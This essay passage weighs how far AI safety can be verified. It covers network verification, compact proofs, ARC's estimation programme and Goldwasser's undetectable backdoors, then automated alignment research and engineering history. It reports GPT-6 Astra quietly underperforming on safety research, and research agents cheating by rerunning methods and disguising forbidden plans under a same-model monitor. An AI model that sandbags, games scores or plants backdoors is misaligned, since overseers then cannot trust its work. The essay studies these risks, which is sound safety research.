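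One set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 weights. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The three best tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for it. But each property covers only changes to the pixels of one picture, so a proof that no such change makes the network mistake a car for a dog doesn't apply to another photograph of a car.

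Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they multiply activations together. The transformers in the competition's image-classification test have at most 76,000 weights, and a language model with a billion weights is more than 13,000 times larger. The test allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. However, the designers had already removed most of the problems that have counterexamples, so the test may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof.

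The problems closest to chatbot safety use networks with about 4,000 weights. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks every point in a box drawn around several rewordings of the sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems and found a misclassified point in 662 of the boxes. A point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so some of these failures could never happen. A successful proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

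The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* points out that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. The chatbot problems avoid this difficulty by representing "sentences that mean the same" as a box of numbers. This substitution is one form of the specification problem.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. In the main track, the tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers don't yet require it to produce a proof that others can recheck, though they want to eventually. For now, anyone relying on such a result has to trust the tool.

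Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied these methods to sparse autoencoders. They took a sentence, allowed synonyms for its words, and proved limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could be from GPT-2's real activations. The gap grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features mean much there. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen were about pathogens, but after a slight rewording the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the reworded request through.

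Retraining an autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a change of synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word. They also had to treat each layer separately, because the tools can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

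### Turning an explanation into a proof

Bound propagation makes almost no use of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether explaining a network's mechanism could make a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can check them all. This proves a model's accuracy exactly, but the proof is very long. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

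In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and then copy what they attend to. Sequences like 50, 49, 49, 49 are difficult because the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model handles a complicated sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them to check. Further facts about the mechanism shortened the proof again:

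| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, but it allows for an error rate of up to 4.7% when the true rate is 0.08%. Shortening a proof loosens its bound because each simplification ignores some detail of the model, and the proof has to allow for the harm that detail could do.

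A better explanation of a model improves the trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. One technique separates a quantity into its average and a small remainder, which works because the researchers knew which quantities barely change. Without it, the shortest proof in the table would be about the same length but would guarantee only 34.9%. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely.

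Researchers can judge an explanation by the guarantee it supports rather than by how convincing it sounds. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this for small networks that had learned to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. Its explanation led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations, which had seemed plausible but didn't fully account for what the networks did.

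### Why unexplained noise spoils a proof

No explanation matches a real network exactly, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as it possibly could. Suppose the error after one layer is at most ε. If the next layer can magnify an error by a factor of K and adds up to δ of its own, then

new error ≤ Kε + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error passes 10,000 after 20 layers. The real errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can't use this unless someone can show why they cancel.

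Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in single-layer models. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices, and a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Some proofs that used similarly crude limits elsewhere in the model guaranteed correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

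They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise doesn't build up. If so, better interpretability won't be enough to produce short proofs about large models. An explanation could correctly describe every part of the model that has a recognisable purpose, and the remaining noise would still make the bound too loose to be useful.

Another obstacle is that each proof has to be written by hand. To avoid this, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof about its model. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe many layers. For a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type but none for the whole model.

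Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron at once. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. This gives researchers a way to measure the problem Nanda raised with his example of pointed objects and socks, where two features are harmless separately but not together. They can't yet use it to identify which combinations are dangerous.

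### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might have to assume that noise behaves typically, instead of assuming the worst about it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has built its research programme on this idea. ARC wants to use a network's structure to calculate how the network will probably behave, without running it on samples or proving the result.

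For example, suppose the input x to the two-neuron network follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each neuron's average output is then about 0.40, so we can calculate that the average of f(x) is about 0.80 without running the network. If the neurons were independent, the variance of f(x) would be 0.68, but the true value is 0.36 because one neuron is always off when the other is on. An estimate that accounts for how the two neurons vary together gives the correct variance.

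ARC's method, cumulant propagation, does this layer by layer. It tracks averages, variances and correlations among small groups of neurons but leaves out more complicated correlations, whereas a proof would have to allow for the worst case of those.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a target for such methods. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on 10,000 random inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would make a structural estimate at least as accurate in the same computing time. The estimate has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

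The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC illustrates but doesn't formally define. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it outputs 1 almost everywhere. A mechanistic estimate would count only those hundred inputs, unless the explanation included a reason for the others to behave the same way. ARC hopes that a method at least as good as sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

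ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations. They would be input for an algorithm and might be as long and incomprehensible as the network. If the programme succeeded, developers could learn how likely a network is to fail without anyone understanding it in the usual sense.

By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems and believed it had done so for networks with random weights. It published the second result in 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. In theory, for a network with n neurons in each layer, the new method is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, if the network is wide enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than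 a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling, but often took longer to run because nobody had tried to optimise the code for the hardware.

This is a real advance, but it applies to networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Training can create the complicated correlations that cumulant propagation ignores. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. It has reported only partial progress on trained networks, for the case where the network has one very wide hidden layer and training changes only the final set of weights.

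### Very rare outputs

ARC is most interested in failures too rare to show up in any feasible number of tests. It imagines a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three separate chances, but estimating the combined chance directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

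As with Nanda's layers of defence, the estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the chance of an alarm is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A useful explanation would have to reveal any such connection, and a model that misbehaves on purpose is likely to have one.

On random networks, ARC's method estimates the probabilities of rare events better than sampling does. With about as many operations as it takes to run N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

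Researchers have also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models, and methods based on sampling still do best. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied how often a model would choose one particular token. Its most successful method was importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that change. If an output has a chance of one in a billion on ordinary inputs and one in a hundred on the altered ones, each occurrence counts as a ten-millionth of an occurrence. The method can badly underestimate the risk if the altered inputs miss one of the ways the output can occur. Methods based on the model's activations also beat ordinary sampling, but not by as much. Jacob Hilton of ARC says in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then turned to simpler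 networks to work on the theory.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, would give a total probability of one in a billion, and a researcher could estimate each stage from a manageable number of samples. The paper targets probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, which is about the range that matters for a widely used model. But the event it considers is the choice of a single token, which a computer can recognise perfectly. ARC acknowledges that a very capable model might fool a catastrophe detector, in which case even an exact estimate of how often the detector triggers would be misleading.

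Good estimates could also change how developers train models. Ordinary training can't correct a disastrous response to a situation that never comes up in training. ARC hopes to train on the estimated loss instead, which would include rare disasters. It has done this for a simple task in which one small network imitates another, but the results were no better than with ordinary training. It says it is a long way from training leading models like this. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet and plans to spend the next six months on it.

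### Flaws that no efficient search can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors can be practically impossible to find. A backdoor is a planted flaw that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid signature. Someone who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

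They also proved a stronger result for certain simple kinds of network whose training begins with a large set of random numbers. A trainer can secretly choose numbers that look random but aren't, and then even an investigator who has all the weights and training data can't efficiently distinguish the altered network from one trained with random numbers. Both results assume, as most of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution.

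The stronger result limits every method in this section. An efficient verifier that approved honest networks of this kind and rejected altered ones would be telling them apart, which the theorem rules out. So any efficient verifier must either approve some networks with backdoors or refuse to approve nearly all the honest ones. No general, efficient method can therefore guarantee that finished weights from an untrusted source contain no backdoor.

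The theorem applies only when someone deliberately chooses the supposedly random numbers, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such flaws. The stronger version doesn't cover today's language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to think that flaws learned from data are easier to investigate. Suppose an attacker can influence training only by labelling examples, some of which contain the trigger. If this installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger from those labels. An investigator with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn to recognise it too, so this attack cannot install a backdoor whose trigger is too well hidden for the investigator to learn.

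Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker could install the backdoor and the investigator could reconstruct it when the secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

A flaw that arises by accident also has to be something that training can learn, so it is probably more like Kaneko's backdoors than Goldwasser's. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who train their own models and trust their own random numbers, but not for a company that downloads weights from a stranger. Kaneko's investigator also starts with labelled examples of inputs that trigger the flaw, which a safety auditor usually lacks. The result concerns how hard it is to work out what known triggers have in common, not how hard it is to discover that one exists.

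Someone who watches the training can see more than someone who receives only the finished weights. In one version of its programme, ARC would build the explanation alongside the network, using the same random numbers as the training and at most about as much computing time. The record would then include the numbers that Goldwasser's dishonest trainer has to disguise.

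## Whether AI researchers will speed up understanding as much as capability

Nanda doubts that human researchers can make interpretability highly reliable in time, but he allows that AI systems might, because they could do thousands of years' worth of research before superintelligence arrives. The same systems would speed up the work that leads to superintelligence, so whether interpretability becomes reliable in time depends largely on which kind of research they help more.

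A simple model shows how much, though its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need U years to understand networks well enough to verify a very capable system, and that dangerous capability arrives in T years. AI speeds up the first kind of research by a factor of s and the second by a factor of r, and a pause in capability research adds d years. Understanding comes first only if

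U/s < T/r + d

With U = 5 and T = 2, the results are:

| Speed-up from AI (s = r) | Pause | Understanding arrives in | Dangerous capability arrives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2 | None | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 1 year | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |

Speeding up understanding and capability equally doesn't change which comes first, because it divides both times by the same number. But it does shorten the gap between them, and therefore the pause needed to close it. Without AI, the pause would have to last more than three years. If AI doubled both speeds, it would have to last more than a year and a half, and if AI made both ten times faster, less than four months would be enough. For understanding to come first without any pause, AI would have to speed it up more than 2.5 times as much as capability (s > 2.5r).

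This assumes that interpretability researchers can keep using the best models during the pause, and that the pause stops capability research. Amodei has suggested using a national lead to pause, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But a partial pause can fall short. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that computing power for reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59% the following week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. If that other work had advanced dangerous capability just as well, a one-year pause of this kind would add only about eight weeks. The other work probably advances it less,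 and these figures cover one week at one company, but d can clearly be much shorter than the official length of a pause.

### How much AI helps capability research

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier rate suggests that r is already between 1.3 and 3. OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that its agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

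Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Agents also often need help with longer work. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

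People still supply most of the ideas. The researchers who pretrained GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

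None of these success rates is a value of r. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks. It also says it can't assume safety research will keep pace. The company has put more people on the problem, and the documented time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That speeds up safety research whether or not AI does, but a company can't keep adding staff as fast as it can add agents.

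### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help people build the next model. The company had some reason for hope, because *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that agents had outperformed human researchers on one well-defined problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

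A larger study followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. It used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote down a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score before trying again. On each of three to five tests, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't do well by exploiting a single test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another would score √(0.8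 × 0.2), or 40%, and a method that achieved nothing on one test would score zero.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and people closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

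The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. But Chen and colleagues also started some agents from the human ideas, and those did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On problems like these, people may have little to add once they have built the tests.

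The more important limit for verification is that the agents were looking for training that makes a model deceive less often, which they could find without anyone better understanding the computation that makes it deceive. The study shows that AI can speed up the repair of known faults, but it provides little evidence about s in the model above.

The study also shows how abilities that a score doesn't cover can decline. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Those drops may be partly due to chance, but they were just small enough to pass the check.

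### Choosing what to study

Somebody also has to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

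Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

The models might do better with more time or a chance to debate. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and no web search. Another suggested letting several models debate, since only the researchers had been able to discuss the proposals. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

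Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about after discussion, and to 77% when they also dropped pairs with similar scores. The test therefore contains only the clearest cases, and the rest may have no reliable answer to train a model on.

Results in capability research are easier to check than results in research on understanding models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI development and let them design experiments, which a separate agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power (range 1.15 to 4.4). This efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the models' final scores have not accelerated in the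 same way.

TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. TasteVal tested how efficiently models investigated a problem they were given, while TASTE tested how well they judged which problem and approach were worth the effort. The origin of OpenAI's central ideas suggests that models may also be weak at making these choices in capability research. But capability researchers discover a bad choice when the new model scores no better, while safety researchers may not discover one until a dangerous model exists.

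### Can a computer score an explanation?

AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, because agents can try hundreds of approaches and keep the best, and developers can train the next model on the results. It is hard to score whether an explanation of a network is true and complete. If most work on understanding is similarly hard to score, AI researchers will speed up understanding much less than capability.

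There is a good case that understanding need not lag behind capability, because computers can grade some of the work automatically. A computer can test the label on a neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. It can test a proposed circuit by switching off parts of it and checking whether the model behaves as predicted. It can also check formal proofs, which AI now writes in bulk. Auditing games have a known answer because someone planted the flaw. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that the safety community should build a large collection of such tasks, so that AI companies compete on them as they do on coding.

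AI agents can already do some of this work. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features. Each agent had to write its own test sentences and find the feature that best represented the concept. To score well, a feature for Portuguese had to ignore English text about Portuguese. When one text fit the concept and another didn't, the best agent's features correctly identified the one that fit about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for features chosen by experts.

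The agents did much worse when the researchers used the features to change what the model wrote. Their best score was 31 out of 100, compared with 58 for the experts' features. Agents also frequently misread their own measurements. Still, the agents that did well were mostly those that do well on general tests of ability (the rank correlation was 0.8). This suggests that interpretability skills improve as models do, which would help understanding keep up with capability.

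It is harder, but possible, to score how complete an explanation is. When Tigges and colleagues replaced strong neuron activations with what their descriptions predicted, they recovered 73% of the lost performance. A company could have thousands of agents try to raise that figure to 99%, with a new score every few minutes. That possibility is the best reason to think understanding could speed up dramatically.

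But the figure is an average, so it could rise even if the agents ignored a mechanism that matters once in a billion words. Similarly, Nanda's team spent months in 2024 reducing the error of its sparse autoencoders and learned little. Agents could have made the same reductions in days without learning any more.

AI could now write the proofs about trained networks that Gross and colleagues had to write by hand, but labour may not be the bottleneck. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel out, and if they are right, more labour won't help to find one.

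Slow feedback is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. In the 48 hours of their experiment, an agent could complete up to 96 half-hour training runs, but could make only one attempt to address a fault that takes two days to appear. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

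It matters a great deal how much of the work resists scoring. Suppose AI makes 80% of capability research ten times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before. Then

r = 1/(0.8/10 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6

If AI can do the same for only half of the work on understanding, s is about 1.8. With U = 5 and T = 2, understanding takes 2.75 years and dangerous capability takes about seven months. Closing the gap would require a pause of more than two years, compared with ten months if both had sped up by a factor of 3.6. The half that people still have to do accounts for 2.5 of the 2.75 years, so making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten times would hardly help.

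### Relying on models that nobody has verified

Even a high s is of little use if people can't trust the research. Developers would be using unverified models to produce the evidence that later models are safe. thezvi points out that a misaligned model in this position could ensure its successor is misaligned too.

Astra's poor work on safety tasks shows that the problem has already begun, probably without any such plan. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that one researcher who used Astra to study sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. In OpenAI's matched tests, the performance gap between safety and capabilities tasks was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 percentage points during it. One of the automated graders used in training tended to score quiet underperformance above both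 open refusal and the full work, though OpenAI can't say whether this caused the gap.

When OpenAI left out every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the difference shrank to 0.75 points. The company therefore thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down.

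If Astra's ratio of 10% on safety tasks to 16% on capabilities tasks held for research as a whole and r were 2, s would be 1.25 whatever the motive, and understanding would take four years instead of two and a half. The motive does matter a lot for trust, because a cautious model leaves work undone, while a hostile one could hand over finished work with a flaw in it.

Tools that researchers build from a suspect model may share its faults. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it usually starts as a copy of the model under study. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes experiments in which Fornasiere and colleagues planted odd behaviours in models. Oracles built from an altered model were worse at detecting the behaviour planted in that model than at detecting one planted in another. An oracle built from an earlier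 version of the model might avoid this problem, but the researchers haven't shown that it could still interpret the later version's activations.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a model's output and evaluating the process that produced it. Judging the output is enough when the answer is easy to check, so frmsaul argues that people can give such tasks even to models they don't trust. A proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, and a hidden test can measure a training method whatever its inventor intended. Evaluating outputs works for the tasks that AI speeds up most, but not for judgments such as whether a safety technique will still work on a more capable model.

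Chen and colleagues also checked how the agents got their results. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and could not change the paper afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used forbidden data. After the runs, a further check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, it had copied the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan, but none of those came close to winning.

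The monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote it. Using the same model is a reasonable way to catch careless cheating, but if the model were trying to deceive its developers, the monitor could have the same aim. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Using another company's model as the monitor would make shared motives less likely, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same problems.

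Another answer is to let an older model, which people have had longer to study, work on its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

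If each model checks the next, errors accumulate. If each handover has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is about 90%, and a company that releases a model every two months would get through ten in under two years. People could stop the errors from accumulating by checking some generations independently, but they would need a method that doesn't rely on the earlier models.

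## How other engineering fields made safety checkable

Older engineering fields found ways to check dangerous products without trusting their makers. An inspector can compare a boiler with a published code, and a regulator can refuse a drug that fails its trials. Most of these checks came only after many deaths. Optimists and pessimists about AI both appeal to this history, but tend to cite different parts of it.

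| Technology | Came into use | Theory of its main failures | Failures that forced change | What made it checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | High-pressure engines from about 1800 | Thermodynamics, about 1850 | 233 explosions on US steamboats, 1816–1848; Brockton factory, 1905 | Inspection, insurance and a US code in 1915 |
| Iron railway bridges | 1820s | Bending of beams, by 1826; metal fatigue, 1850s and 1860s | Dee, 1847; Tay, 1879 | Safety margins, load tests and rules on wind |
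| Aircraft | First flight 1903; regular passenger services from 1919 | Lift of wings, by 1918; growth of fatigue cracks, 1960s | Two Comet airliners, 1954 | Fatigue tests on whole aircraft, certification, scheduled inspections |
| Nuclear reactors | First reactor 1942; power stations from 1954 | Chain reactions, before 1942 | Three Mile Island, 1979; Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 | Physics, licensing and risk analysis |
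| Medicines | Aspirin from 1899 | Aspirin's mechanism, 1971 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937; thalidomide, 1957–1961 | Controlled trials, which US law required from 1962 |
| Software | 1950s | Methods of proving programs correct, late 1960s | Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–1987 | Mostly testing; a full proof for the seL4 kernel in 2009 |

### Exploding boilers

James Watt ran his steam engines at low pressure, 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, because he thought higher pressures would make boilers explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. The consequences included 233 explosions on American steamboats from 1816 to 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097, according to a 1992 paper by software safety researcher Nancy Leveson (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021).

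Engineers quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens it. They fitted valves to release steam at dangerous pressures and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Nobody understood boilers well enough to design reliable safety devices, and the designers had assumed that operators would be careful and well trained. Many were neither, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. Leveson thought that software engineering in 1992 lagged behind computer hardware much as boilers had lagged behind engines.

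The explosions led the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers for six years, with help from the US government's first grant for technological research. The institute disproved several popular theories about the explosions and published guidelines for building safer boilers.

Governments were slower to make rules. A committee of the British Parliament recommended frequent inspections in 1817, but nothing came of it. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, by which time 41% of all the steamboats ever built had been lost in accidents, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed a weak law in 1838. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger one. The new law barred officials from licensing a passenger steamboat that didn't comply, so it required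 a check before deployment.

Leveson credits the 1852 law with solving the problem of steamboat boiler explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1995) compared explosions and deaths with the amount of traffic. It found that the law reduced explosions dramatically at first, but that travel had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. It also suggests that government research may have helped more than regulation. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats one of the new requirements, the Evans safety guard introduced by the Treasury, as a failure.

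Congress had left out locomotives and factories. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and only 14 in Britain, which by then enforced high standards. That March, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A manager at a boiler insurance company blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Massachusetts then wrote rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915. Most states later made it law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

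One rule in that code shows what "checkable" can mean. Steam pushes a boiler's walls apart, and the stress in the metal is the pressure times the boiler's radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. The highest pressure the code allows is therefore

P = S·t·E / (R·F)

S is the stress at which the metal breaks, t the thickness of the plate, R the radius of the boiler, and E the strength of the riveted seam compared with solid plate. F is a safety factor, which the code set at 5. A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plates that break at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and seams 80% as strong as the plates may run at up to about 147 pounds per square inch.

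An inspector can check this with a ruler and a table, without knowing any thermodynamics. The factor of 5 allows for what nobody can calculate, such as hidden cracks and careless riveting. The margin works because the danger rises with a quantity that people can measure and limit. Nobody has found such a quantity for deception in a language model, so it isn't clear what a developer would apply a safety margin to.

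### Structures that passed their tests

Bridge builders started with better theory than boilermakers, since engineers could calculate the stress in a simple beam by 1826. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the Dee at Chester had a more complex design, with long cast-iron girders reinforced by wrought-iron bars, and he misjudged how the two would work together. In May 1847, less than a year after the bridge opened, a girder broke under a train and five people died. A royal commission then found by experiment that a moving load bends a beam more than the same load at rest, and that repeated loading can break iron that would easily bear the load once. It recommended that no load exceed a sixth of the breaking weight.

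A safety margin helps only against the forces a designer has thought of. In February 1878 a government inspector spent three days on the new Tay Bridge in Scotland, ran heavy locomotives over it and approved it. He noted that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind, but he never did. On 28 December 1879 the bridge fell in a gale while a train was crossing, killing all of the about 75 people on board. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind, and the inquiry also found bad construction and maintenance. British engineers afterwards designed railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot.

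The locomotives were a good test of whether the bridge could carry the weight of trains. In the earlier bound on failure rates, gales belong to the share of real use that the tests never included, so testing with another thousand locomotives would have revealed nothing about whether the bridge could withstand a gale.

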